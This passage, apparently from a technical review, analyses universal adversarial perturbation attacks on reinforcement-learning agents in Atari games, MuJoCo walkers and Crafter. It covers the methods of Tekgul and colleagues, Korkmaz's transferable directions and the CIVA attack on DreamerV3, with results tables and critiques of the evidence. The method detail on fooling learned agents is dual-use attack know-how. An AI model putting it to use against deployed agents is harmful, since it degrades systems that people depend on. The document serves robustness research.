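| Freeway, 0.01 | 34 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 34 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Freeway, 0.05 | 34 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In Pong the scores are so close to the minimum that they barely show which attack is better. The Freeway scores separate the attacks slightly better. At a budget of 0.01, the agent still crosses the road four times under UAP-O, but never under FGSM. Budgets above 0.02 do not make the attacks more effective, and under UAP-S the agent scores slightly more at 0.05 than at 0.02. This is to be expected, because the search stops once it has changed the action in 95% of the recorded states, even if the budget allows a larger perturbation.

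The OSFW score of −20.0 in the first row has a standard deviation of 3.0, while the OSFW(U) scores do not vary. Nine games lost by 21 points and one lost by 11 would produce this mean and standard deviation. OSFW's results also varied widely against A2C in Breakout and against PPO in Freeway. Tekgul and colleagues attribute this to OSFW computing its perturbation from the opening of each episode, which in Freeway may not give the attacker enough information about the rest of the game.

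At the same ε, the attacks also change the image by different amounts. FGSM and both versions of OSFW change every pixel by the full ε, except where the gradient is zero. UAP-S and UAP-O use DeepFool, which searches for small changes, so many pixels in their patterns stay well below the limit. Comparing the attacks at equal ε therefore understates how efficient UAP-S and UAP-O are. Tekgul and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks' objectives and expect the two UAP patterns to be harder to notice. However, rounding to whole grey levels would erase the faintest parts of these patterns.

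The patterns had to change 95% of the agent's actions on recorded states, but the published results are scores, which don't show how many actions changed during play. Tekgul and colleagues report that the action change rate under attack was lower in Freeway than in the other games and fell to between 20% and 30% in some episodes, which suggests that the patterns did not always reach 95% during play. DQN's return in Freeway fell from 34 to between 0 and 4, so if this rate is the share of actions that the attack altered, an attack may do that much damage while leaving most of the agent's actions unchanged. A Freeway player spends most of its time walking forward, so an attack might only need to stop it at the right moments.

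### Is speed the obstacle?

Tekgul and colleagues present their attacks as real-time and stress that adding a stored pattern is much faster than earlier methods. Their yardstick is the time between two frames at 60 frames a second, 16.7 milliseconds, minus the time the agent needs to choose and carry out its action. They measured the following for Pong, on a workstation with an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card:

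| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 16.3 ms | 15.7 ms | 15.7 ms |
| During play: adding a stored pattern | 0.027 ms | 0.027 ms | 0.027 ms |
| During play: FGSM | 1.3 ms | 2.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| During play: OSFW | 5.3 s | 7.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Before play: OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 7.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Before play: UAP-S | 36 s | 42 s | 11 s |
| Before play: UAP-O | 138 s | 138 s | 56 s |

Adding a stored pattern is about 50 to 80 times faster than FGSM, but FGSM is already fast enough to attack an Atari agent on a workstation. It takes 8% of the time available per frame against DQN and 13% against PPO and A2C, so on this network the attacker's computer would have to be at least seven times slower before FGSM missed a frame. The speed difference could matter with a much larger network or a cheap processor on board a robot.

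An attacker could avoid most of the delay that seems to make the speed argument stronger against OSFW. Tekgul and colleagues calculate that the attack misses 102 states on average while the attacker takes five to seven seconds to compute the pattern, but this delay comes from doing all the work at the end. The pattern depends on a sum of gradients, one for each of the first k states, and the attacker can compute one such gradient within a single frame, as in FGSM. An attacker who adds each gradient to a running total as the state arrives would have the pattern ready almost as soon as the k-th state has passed. Pan and colleagues classify OSFW as a real-time attack. Its remaining drawbacks are that it leaves the opening undisturbed and must start afresh in each episode.

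UAP-O takes three to five times as long to compute as UAP-S, which fits the short steps described above. The UAP-O times for DQN and PPO are identical, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error. Both attacks need a search of at most a few minutes, and the resulting pattern can be used in any number of games.

The attacks differ in whether the attacker needs access to the agent's memory. FGSM requires it, because the attacker has to rewrite stored observations. Tekgul and colleagues regard UAP-S and OSFW(U) as not requiring it, because the attacker adds the right part of the pattern to each observation as it comes in. That works if every state consists of four new frames, which is one way to read their description of the agent. The attacker then adds the four parts in turn and only has to stay synchronized with the agent. In the usual design, though, successive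 states share three observations. An observation that arrives with the part meant for the newest position keeps that part after moving to the second-newest position, where UAP-S requires a different one. To apply UAP-S exactly, the attacker would have to rewrite the stored observations at every step, as with FGSM. UAP-O avoids this problem because its pattern is the same in all positions and so stays correct as the observation moves through the stack.

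The attackers in these tests also added their perturbations to the 84 × 84 greyscale frames, after the program had shrunk the console's screen. The threat model therefore assumes an attacker who can read the agent's memory and the network's weights, and can change each frame between preprocessing and memory, but cannot write to the memory itself. This is a narrow case, though it may occur in some systems, for example where one program prepares the frames and another runs the agent.

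### Two simulated walkers

Tekgul and colleagues also tested the attacks outside Atari, on two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Walker2d, the agent controls a two-legged figure that moves in a plane, and in Humanoid, it controls a more complex body with many joints. The researchers used pretrained PPO agents and averaged the returns over 50 episodes. Each state in these tasks holds a single observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack.

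The actions are continuous, like the forces on the joints, so there is no list of Q-values to search. The attacker uses the critic instead. It looks for one perturbation r that lowers the critic's estimate by more than a chosen amount α:

V(s + r) + α < V(s).

The search otherwise runs as before. It uses DeepFool to compute the additions, and its target rate is 95%. FGSM and both versions of OSFW use the critic's gradient in the same way.

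All the attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to fool the agents effectively, twenty times the largest budget in the main Atari tests. The ratio means little, because these states describe the body's position and motion rather than pixel brightness. Tekgul and colleagues explain that the attacks needed this much because lowering the critic's estimate of a state's value does not necessarily change what the agent does. The policy, a separate part of the agent, picks the action. They suggest copying the policy instead and searching for a perturbation that changes its action probabilities as much as possible, but they left this for later work.

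This may also be why a universal perturbation could beat the per-state attack. FGSM was the strongest attack in Humanoid, but in Walker2d UAP-S lowered the return more at ε = 0.12 and above. A perturbation fitted to each state can lower V more and still reduce the return less, because V is only a proxy for the return the attacker wants to lower. Another possible reason is that FGSM takes a single step, which becomes less accurate at large budgets.

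FGSM was again fast enough, taking about 0.3 of the 7.9 milliseconds available. OSFW took 20 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit, but by much less than in Pong. The universal search took 9 seconds for Walker2d and 36 seconds for Humanoid.

### Why l∞ patterns worked here and failed in 2019

The near-total defeats at ε = 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels, seem hard to reconcile with the results of Hussenot and colleagues, whose constant l∞ masks had hardly any effect in Space Invaders at up to about 3 grey levels. The difference is especially puzzling for OSFW(U), which uses almost the same method as those masks. Both add up gradients from a recording, take the signs and multiply by ε.

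| | 2019 l∞ mask | OSFW(U) | UAP-O | UAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations in the gradient | newest only | all four | all four | all four |
| Patterns per state | one | four | one | four |
| Search | one step | one step | many steps | many steps |
| Recorded states used | whole episode | first k | critical states | critical states |
| Games | Space Invaders | Pong, Breakout, Freeway | the same three | the same three |

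The attacks differ in how they treat the stack of four observations. The signs of the 2019 mask come from the newest observation alone, although during play the same mask is soon added to all four. For some pixel, the gradient of the loss might be +1 in the newest observation and −1 in each of the three older ones, for example if the network compares the newest picture with earlier ones. The 2019 mask brightens this pixel in all four, which changes the loss by ε · (1 − 3) = −2ε and makes the agent more confident. A single pattern computed from all four observations darkens the pixel and raises the loss by 2ε. OSFW(U) can brighten it in the newest observation and darken it in the others, which raises the loss by 4ε.

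This handicap can't be the full explanation, since the l2 masks of 2019 had it too and still ruined the agents' play. But an l2 mask can change a few pixels by a large amount, so those masks were strong enough to work despite the handicap, while an l∞ mask of 3 grey levels may not have been.

The 2022 results also show that some features of an l∞ pattern are not essential, at least in these games. UAP-O worked with one pattern for all four positions, so four separate patterns are not needed. OSFW(U) worked with a single step and no filter, so neither the long search nor the choice of critical states is needed. The 2019 mask used one step and one pattern, and it was fitted to only a quarter of the agent's input.

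The choice of games may also explain the difference in results. In Pong, a slightly misplaced paddle loses the point, while an agent in Space Invaders can keep scoring with badly aimed shots. Tekgul and colleagues' episodes probably also resembled one another more, which helps a pattern fitted to a single recording. They remark that Atari games of the same kind do not deviate much from one episode to the next, whereas Hussenot and colleagues used sticky actions, which make episodes diverge. Running OSFW(U) in Space Invaders, with and without sticky actions, would separate the effect of the game from that of the method.

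Tekgul and colleagues also applied OSFW(U) to the image classifier VGG-16 with a budget of 10 grey levels. It changed the label on at most 30% of the ImageNet photographs, against 78% for the original universal algorithm. They conclude that averaging gradients works in Atari because the states are so similar, and that UAP-S would work better in a more varied setting. OSFW(U) probably did poorly on photographs more because it takes a single step than because it averages gradients. The 2025 method that reached 98.4% on the same network with the same budget also followed the gradient of an average loss, but it took many steps.

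## Directions that work across states, episodes and games

An attacker can fit one pattern that works across a whole recording even if the agent is sensitive to different changes in different states. In the two-pixel example, the shortest step that flips the action in state A leaves the margin in state B unchanged, but a search over both states finds one pattern that flips the action in each. A fitted pattern's success may therefore show only that the search found a compromise between the states.

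In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) ran a stricter test that used one random state instead of searching over many. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task such as a game.) Korkmaz found the direction in which the smallest change to that state would alter the agent's action, then added a perturbation in that direction to every state of another episode or even another game. In many cases the agent's score collapsed.

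### From one state to another game

Let v(s) be the direction from state s to the nearest point at which the agent would choose another action. Every perturbation has the same l2 length κ, and the settings differ in where the direction comes from:

- **New direction for each state:** sᵢ + κ · v(sᵢ)/‖v(sᵢ)‖₂. This is a per-input attack and serves as the baseline.
- **Another episode:** s′ᵢ + κ · v(s)/‖v(s)‖₂, where s is a random state from one episode and the s′ᵢ are all the states of a different episode of the same game.
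- **Another game:** s′ᵢ + κ · v(s_M)/‖v(s_M)‖₂, where s_M is a random state of game M and the s′ᵢ come from a different game M′.
- **Another training algorithm:** the same sum, but v comes from one agent and the agent under attack learned with a different algorithm. The game may be the same or different.

Korkmaz computed v in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the perturbed state s* that minimises c · J(s*) + ‖s* − s‖₂², where J is a loss that falls as the agent shifts away from its original action and c is the weight on J. The elastic-net method adds an l1 penalty, λ‖s* − s‖₁, which favours changing fewer pixels.

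The direction covers the whole state, so with stacked observations the attacker has to rewrite stored observations to apply it exactly, as with UAP-S.

### Measuring the damage

Korkmaz defines a high-sensitivity direction by lost return, not by changed actions. The measure is

impact = (clean return − return under attack) / (clean return − lowest return),

where the lowest return is what the agent earns by taking the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had played to lose.

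Dividing by this range makes games with different score scales and minimums comparable. In Pong, for example, a fall from 21 points to 10 halves the return but is an impact of 0.26. However, the lowest return depends on which action counts as worst, and in a 2023 paper Korkmaz replaced it with a fixed minimum score for each game.

The attacks targeted Double DQN agents, whose training corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. The table gives the average impact on these agents over ten episodes, with elastic-net results first and Carlini–Wagner results second.

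| Game | New direction for each state | One direction, another episode | One direction, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.03 |
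| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.05 |

The values in the noise column are low because Korkmaz chose κ so that noise of that length would do little harm. The paper doesn't report κ's value, so readers can't compare the size of these perturbations with the budgets of other attacks.

In every game except TimePilot, one borrowed direction computed with the elastic-net method did at least as much damage as a new direction for each state. Elastic-net directions from other games also did far more damage than noise in all six. Carlini–Wagner directions from other games ruined play in RoadRunner and Pong, but did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Whether a direction carries over to another game depends heavily on how the attacker computes it.

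### A steady push towards one action

A fixed direction can lower an agent's return more than a new direction computed for each state. This doesn't contradict the bound on universal patterns, because that bound doesn't apply to returns. Each new direction leads to the nearest change of action, which may not lower the return much.

In JamesBond, the per-state attack made the agent choose a variety of wrong actions, and its impact was only 0.10. The fixed direction repeatedly pushed the agent towards action 12, which kept it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck where almost any other action would probably have freed it. These repeated actions are the counterpart of the dominant labels seen with photographs.

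Korkmaz measured the push by counting the states in which the perturbation changed the action, and then the share of those changes that led to one particular action:

| Game | Action | Share of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 71% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 35% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 (both move left) | 28% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 19% |

The paper describes the fixed direction in JamesBond as shifting all actions towards action 12, but about two thirds of the changes were to other actions. The direction still pushes the agent towards particular actions. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so two of them would receive about 11% of the changes if these were spread evenly. The table omits the fooling rate.

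Korkmaz also recorded, at each step of the attacked game, which action the agent would have taken without the perturbation. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the mix of these actions was about the same as in normal play. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber it differed considerably, which suggests that the attack led the agent into different situations. A fooling rate measured on a recording of normal play is therefore less reliable for those three games.

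A proof for a simplified agent shows how one direction can work in every state. Suppose the score of each action a is a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨w_a, s⟩. Adding εw_b to the state raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖². If the weights of different actions overlap little, every other score rises by less than a fraction α of that amount, so b gains at least (1 − α)ε‖w_b‖² on every other action. If b never trails by more than d, setting ε = 2d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖²) makes the agent choose b in every state. A random step of the same length barely changes the ranking, because in a high-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to all the weights.

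The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, but it fits the observed pushes towards single actions.

### Agents with different training

The full version of the paper, which Korkmaz first posted in 2021, adds a test on four variants of Double DQN in Pong. The directions came from an agent that used prioritised replay, which repeats the more informative experiences during training, and a duelling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The four attacked agents used both techniques, only one or neither. Directions from Pong had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and directions from another game had an impact between 0.97 and 0.995.

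This is a narrow test of whether the effect depends on the architecture. The standard duelling design keeps DQN's convolutional layers and changes only the last layers, and prioritised replay doesn't change the network at all. Pong is also the least informative game to use, since nearly every direction tested on it in the main experiment had an impact close to 1.

Korkmaz also took directions from ordinary agents and added them to the inputs of agents trained with SA-DDQN, a method that penalises agents for changing their action under small perturbations.

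| Robustly trained agent | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Robust training evidently didn't remove the agents' sensitivity to these directions. But SA-DDQN's guarantees cover changes of up to one grey level per pixel, whereas κ limits the perturbation's l2 length. Without the value of κ, it's unclear whether these perturbations stayed within the range the agents had trained for.

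### Does a lower score mean shared features?

Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games learn the same non-robust features. In image classification, where the term comes from, these are patterns that help a network predict correctly but that a tiny change to the input can alter. A feature must therefore be useful, but the experiments didn't test whether the directions carry any information that helps an agent play. A later version of the paper is titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Directions Across MDPs*. "Directions" describes the measurements better than "features", although the abstract still argues for shared features.

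The best evidence that universal perturbations contain features the network uses is that they push the agent towards one action. If the same perturbation makes an agent move left in many different states, the network may be detecting a feature that favours moving left. Or the agent may have a default action that it takes whenever the input is unfamiliar. An experimenter could test this by perturbing the same agent's input in many unrelated directions. Most of them would produce the same action if it were a default, whereas the action would change with the direction if it depended on specific features.

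The Gaussian control rules out the length of the perturbation as the sole cause. It does not show that two agents share their most sensitive direction, because random noise is a very weak baseline. In a state of 28,224 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.006 with any given direction. A direction taken from another agent with a cosine of 0.1 would be nearly perpendicular to the victim's most sensitive direction, yet its component along that direction would still move the victim's score about 17 times as far as that of typical noise.

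Gaussian noise also differs in shape from an elastic-net perturbation, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels and may add something like a small object to the screen. A better control would shuffle the perturbation's pixels or move the whole pattern elsewhere, keeping the sizes of the changes the same. This control is especially important because elastic-net directions carried over to games where Carlini–Wagner directions failed.

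The agents' shared architecture may explain why the same directions work across games. All the agents learned by variants of Q-learning with similar convolutional networks, whose early filters may respond to the same kinds of edges and spots in any game. Huang and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer between algorithms doesn't rule this out, because their agents also shared a network design. Shared preprocessing is another possible explanation, since every game reached the network in the same format. Trying the directions on an agent with a quite different network or another way of scaling the screen would test these explanations.

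Some evidence counts against a third explanation, that Atari screens look alike. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the paper, Korkmaz reports no correlation between how similar two games' screens look and how much damage a direction taken from one game does in the other. The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how an image network responds to two pictures. But six games give only 15 pairs, and LPIPS may miss similarities that matter to a game-playing network, such as large areas of uniform colour.

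Perhaps the agents are just fragile. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the screens in simple ways that require no gradients and no access to the agent:

| Change to the screen | Impact in BankHeist | Impact in JamesBond | Impact in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, for comparison | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
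| Blur | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 3 degrees | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

These changes are universal in that one rule applies to every screen, but most don't add a fixed pattern. For example, shifting the picture changes different pixels whenever the objects move. The changes are also large in the l∞ norm, since a one-pixel shift can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object. Korkmaz calls them imperceptible based on LPIPS. By that measure, many but not all of them are closer to the original screen than the Carlini–Wagner perturbations are.

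If shifting the picture by one pixel destroys an agent's play, the damage done by a direction computed from another agent is weak evidence that the two agents learned the same feature. But fragility can't explain all of the damage. In three games, elastic-net directions did harm while Carlini–Wagner directions of the same length did none, so the agents weren't equally vulnerable to every structured change of that size.

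### Measuring sensitivity without the score

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the directions themselves, which avoids the problem of fragile scores. For each state sᵢ in a set S, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss that measures departure from the agent's own choice. The matrix

L(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

describes how sensitive the agent is, on average, in every direction. Its leading eigenvector G_S is the direction with the largest average squared slope. To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz computes

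Λ(S′, S) = (G_S′ᵀ L(S) G_S′) / (G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S).

This ratio measures how well the top direction from S′ works on S, relative to the best direction for S. It is 1 if the two directions work equally well on S and 0 if the agent isn't sensitive to the direction from S′ there.

Between separate sets of undisturbed play by the same agent, the ratio Λ was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. The top direction is therefore fairly stable from one run to the next. Λ does not measure how much of the agent's total sensitivity lies along that direction, which could be small even when Λ is 1. *CIVA* attacks DreamerV3 within a low-dimensional subspace, using several directions instead of one.

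Pong has the lowest ratio of the four games, yet almost any transferred direction brought its agent to the lowest possible score in the 2022 tests. A high impact therefore doesn't reliably show how much of an agent's sensitivity is common to different states, let alone different games.

The top direction also changes under attack. With Carlini–Wagner perturbations added to the states, Λ fell to 0.28 in BankHeist, 0.16 in RoadRunner and 0.04 in Pong, but only to 0.95 in Freeway. A pattern fitted to clean recordings may therefore be a poor match for the states an attacked agent sees. These perturbations were computed separately for each input, so one fixed pattern could change the direction less.

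The earlier paper *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) suggests why an agent might stay sensitive to some of the same parts of the screen, which a fixed pattern can perturb in every frame. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much Q-value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred, according to its own estimates for the clean screen. In RoadRunner, an ordinary agent was most sensitive to several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't enter. In BankHeist, one sensitive area coincided with the fuel gauge.

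The same study found that the smallest successful perturbations against robustly trained agents had more of their energy in low spatial frequencies than those against ordinary agents, which made them broader and smoother. This suggests that directions from ordinary agents should work less well on robust ones. They did in RoadRunner, where elastic-net directions had an impact of 0.40 on the robust agent and 0.96 on an ordinary one, but in BankHeist the impact was 0.76 on both.

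In 2022, Korkmaz wrote that ordinary and robustly trained agents share "the exact same" sensitive directions. The 2024 paper describes the directions of robustly trained agents as "disjoint" from those of ordinary agents, largely because pictures showed that the sensitive pixels had moved. The measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. Suppose one agent's margin changes with two pixels at rates (3, 1) and another's at rates (1, 3). Their most sensitive directions differ, but a step along the first agent's direction still moves the second agent's margin 60% as far as an equal step along its own. The transfer results show that robust agents are sensitive to some of the same directions as ordinary agents, but not that they are most sensitive to those directions.

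Other groups have since tested transfer between agents, though apparently not between Atari games. *FLARE* found that universal patterns built with minimum-distance methods were unsuitable as fingerprints because they were not unique to one agent. This supports the idea that agents share weaknesses, although the masks that did serve as fingerprints show that some sensitive directions are specific to one agent.

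Outside games, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer strongly from a substitute model to other models in network intrusion detection, where the agent classifies traffic as harmless or malicious. Because those models all do the same job, the result has little bearing on whether an agent playing Pong shares features with one playing RoadRunner.

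## A world-model agent in Pong, and robot policies: fixed patterns against newer systems

The DQN, PPO and A2C agents that lost to fixed patterns choose each action using only the last four observations. DreamerV3, a newer agent, carries a learned memory from frame to frame. In the *CIVA* experiments, a universal pattern lowered its Pong score by only three points, although the perturbation budget was about nine times the one at which such patterns had made a DQN agent lose nearly every point. In a walking task, however, the universal pattern outperformed every earlier per-frame attack, so memory alone doesn't protect an agent from fixed patterns.

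### An agent with a memory

DreamerV3 comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. At each step it updates a memory h and computes a compact code z for the new screen x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), with zₜ drawn from q(z | hₜ, xₜ),

where a is the action. This part of the agent is the world model. It learns to predict the next code and the reward, and the agent practises its play on these predictions. In the real game it doesn't plan ahead. One network, the actor, computes action probabilities from hₜ and zₜ and draws an action, and another, the critic, estimates the future return.

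The agent in the *CIVA* tests receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time, or 12,288 numbers. The input contains no earlier observations that an attacker could rewrite, so per-frame and universal attackers have the same access to it. Neither can change the agent's memory directly.

The researchers argue that frame-by-frame attacks are weak because the memory dilutes isolated disturbances. Suppose, as a simple example, that the memory keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from each new frame. Disturbing a single frame by d moves the memory by 0.1d. Disturbances of the same size that change sign at random move it by about 0.23d, while a constant disturbance moves it by 0.65d after ten frames and eventually by almost d. A fixed pattern would therefore be more effective against such a memory. A learned memory may behave differently, for example by discounting input that never changes, and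 the current frame also influences the actor immediately through zₜ.

Memory can also prolong the effect of an attack. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-family agents on 20 simulated control tasks and found that early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. They attribute this to disturbances that persist in the agent's internal state.

### Three tasks, six attacks

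*CIVA* trained DreamerV3 separately for Pong, for a two-legged walking figure and for Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements. Each attack could change each pixel value by at most 24 grey levels (an l∞ budget of 24/255, or 0.094). It was tested in one episode on each of five random seeds, starting at step 200 of up to 1,000.

The universal pattern was compared with four earlier per-frame attacks. MAD and DAPGD push the action probabilities away from their clean values, and PA-AD is a learned attacker. Illusory lowers the estimated value of the agent's actions while keeping the altered image close to a predicted clean one. The KL columns give the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked action probabilities.

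| Attack | Pong return | KL in Pong | Walking reward | KL in walking | Crafter return | KL in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – | 952 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Universal pattern | 18 | 0.098 | 731 | 1.000 | 7.1 | 0.310 |
| MAD | 7 | 0.155 | 935 | 0.753 | 8.1 | 1.837 |
| PA-AD | 17 | 0.069 | 787 | 1.350 | 8.1 | 0.913 |
| Illusory | 16 | 0.138 | 795 | 1.018 | 8.1 | 1.562 |
| DAPGD | 19 | 0.080 | 773 | 0.775 | 9.1 | 1.960 |
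| CIVA | 3 | 0.184 | 704 | 1.130 | 7.1 | 0.326 |

In Pong, only DAPGD, an earlier per-frame attack, did less damage than the universal pattern. In the walking task, the universal pattern reduced the agent's reward by 23%, compared with 19% for DAPGD, which was the best of the earlier per-frame attacks on that task. In Crafter, the universal pattern did as much damage as CIVA, the new method.

A two-action agent illustrates the size of the shifts in Pong. If it takes its preferred action 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.098 could lower that to 72%, and CIVA's 0.184 could lower it to between 63% and 64%. Either shift would change DreamerV3's play because it samples its actions, whereas a greedy agent would still choose the preferred action every time. These divergences are averages, though, and a small average can include large shifts when the ball arrives.

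In Crafter, the shift in probabilities was a poor guide to how much an attack lowered the return. The universal pattern and CIVA lowered the return most even though they shifted the probabilities least, while DAPGD shifted them most and lowered the return least. *CIVA* doesn't report a fooling rate for any attack, but it shows the actor's scores at three steps in Pong. CIVA changed the most likely action at all three steps, while Illusory altered the scores but left the most likely action unchanged at one of them.

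### Fixed directions with a changing mix

CIVA is a compromise between a universal pattern and a new perturbation for each frame. The attacker prepares a fixed set of 32 directions and chooses only how to mix them for each frame:

1. Let the agent play undisturbed for 200 steps. For each of the next 600 frames, use eight steps of PGD to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate of the future return.
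2. Put the 600 perturbations into a matrix and keep the 32 perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length (the leading singular vectors).
3. In the game under attack, take eight gradient steps on each frame to find the 32 coefficients that lower the critic's estimate most.
4. Average the result with the previous frame's coefficients, giving the old ones a weight of 0.75 and the new ones 0.25. Clip the perturbation to the budget and add it to the frame.

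CopyCAT, the earlier compromise, chooses among finished masks, at most 18 of them. CIVA can combine its directions in any proportion, and reverse them.

The 32 directions account for about 95% of the squared length of the perturbations, so attacks on different frames have a lot in common, but one fixed pattern may still not work as well. Suppose the best perturbation is +v in half the frames and −v in the other half. A single direction then describes all the perturbations, but their average is zero, and adding v to every frame helps the attack in one half as much as it hurts it in the other. CIVA can handle both halves by changing the sign of one coefficient.

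This flexibility removes the main practical advantage of a universal pattern, because the attacker has to run the agent's networks forwards and backwards during play. The researchers report that CIVA takes roughly a tenth of the time of PGD on all pixels. The smaller number of coefficients doesn't readily explain this speedup, because each step computes the gradient for all 12,288 pixel values before reducing it to 32 numbers.

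To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers changed one at a time, in the walking task only:

| Variant | Reward lost | KL |
|---|---|---|
| CIVA | 26.1% | 1.130 |
| 32 random directions | 6.9% | 0.058 |
| PGD on all pixels, no smoothing | 12.6% | 0.730 |
| CIVA without smoothing | 26.8% | 0.798 |
| Reward predictor in place of the critic | 4.8% | 1.054 |

The result for random directions shows that the choice of directions matters, but random directions are a weak control. In a space of 12,288 dimensions, 32 of them capture on average only 0.26% of a gradient's squared length. The directions in the last row are a better control because they also come from the agent's own networks. They shifted the action probabilities almost as much as CIVA did, but reduced the agent's reward by less than a fifth as much.

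PGD on all pixels can produce any single-frame perturbation that CIVA can, but it did half as much damage. The universal pattern, at 23%, also did more damage than PGD. PGD may have done worse because eight steps are too few to search 12,288 dimensions well, or because a lower estimate from the critic doesn't always mean worse play, as the attacks on simulated walkers through the critic's value estimate had already suggested.

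CIVA did slightly more damage here without smoothing. If the memory diluted rapidly changing perturbations, smoother ones should have worked better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because even without smoothing, CIVA's perturbations stay within the same 32 directions and probably change less than those of PGD on all pixels.

### Are static patterns really weak against DreamerV3?

The researchers think the universal pattern did poorly in Pong because it is static. Results from their other two tasks are evidence against this explanation in general, and the Pong comparison itself has several weaknesses.

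The universal attack they tested takes gradient steps on an average loss such as the KL divergence, whereas the one that defeated the DQN agents, from Tekgul and colleagues, uses DeepFool to search for changed actions. It can therefore favour a pattern that makes the agent surer of its usual action, as MAD can. It also starts from a blank pattern, where the gradient of the loss is zero, as the DAPGD attack in *CIVA* does. The formula scores each observation separately, so it leaves out the pattern's effect on the memory in earlier frames.

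The per-frame baselines have similar problems. In *CIVA*, the network called PA-AD learns to output the whole perturbation by trial and error, without the separate gradient step used in the original PA-AD. This makes it closer to SA-RL, an earlier and much weaker learned attack. That may explain why PA-AD lowered DreamerV3's score by only four points, while MAD lowered it by 14 despite being much weaker than PA-AD against DQN.

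Guo, Fu and colleagues (*WMAttack*, 2026) warn that weak, manually tuned attacks make world-model agents look more robust than they are. They attacked DreamerV3 in 26 Atari games, using an automated search over attack methods and settings. The search achieved a normalised drop in reward of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for a baseline. It also chooses the perturbation budget, so part of the gain may come from larger perturbations. Still, the difference is large enough that a single set of hand-picked attacks is a poor measure of how much DreamerV3 can withstand.

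The samples in *CIVA* are small, and the paper reports averages without the spread. All the Pong averages are whole numbers, and the Crafter averages differ by whole numbers. This would be unlikely for averages over five different episodes, so the researchers may have rounded the figures, or the episodes may have been nearly identical. Differences of one or two points between attacks therefore mean little, but the gap between 18 and 3 is harder to attribute to chance.

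*CIVA* also gives the damage as a percentage of the clean return, which is misleading in Pong because returns range from −21 to 21. The universal pattern lowers the return by 3 points, or 14% of the clean return, and CIVA lowers it by 18, or 86%. As shares of the full range, the losses are 7% and 43%. An agent that finishes a full game with a return of 3 has still won, 21 to 18.

The attack's late start also limits the damage. If the agent scored at an even rate over 1,000 steps, it would lead by about four points before the attack began. Under CIVA, the running score levelled off near 3, which suggests that the agent stopped extending its lead but didn't fall behind.

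The difference in budgets, however, suggests that DreamerV3 is less fragile than DQN. DreamerV3 kept most of its score under a perturbation of 24 grey levels, while 2.55 had been enough against DQN. If the two agents were equally fragile, even a poorly optimised pattern might have done more damage at 24 grey levels. DreamerV3's memory may not be the reason for the difference, because the agents also differ in image size and colour, in training and in how they choose actions. Running both universal attacks on both agents, at both budgets, would show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the agent.

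### Fixed patterns against robot policies

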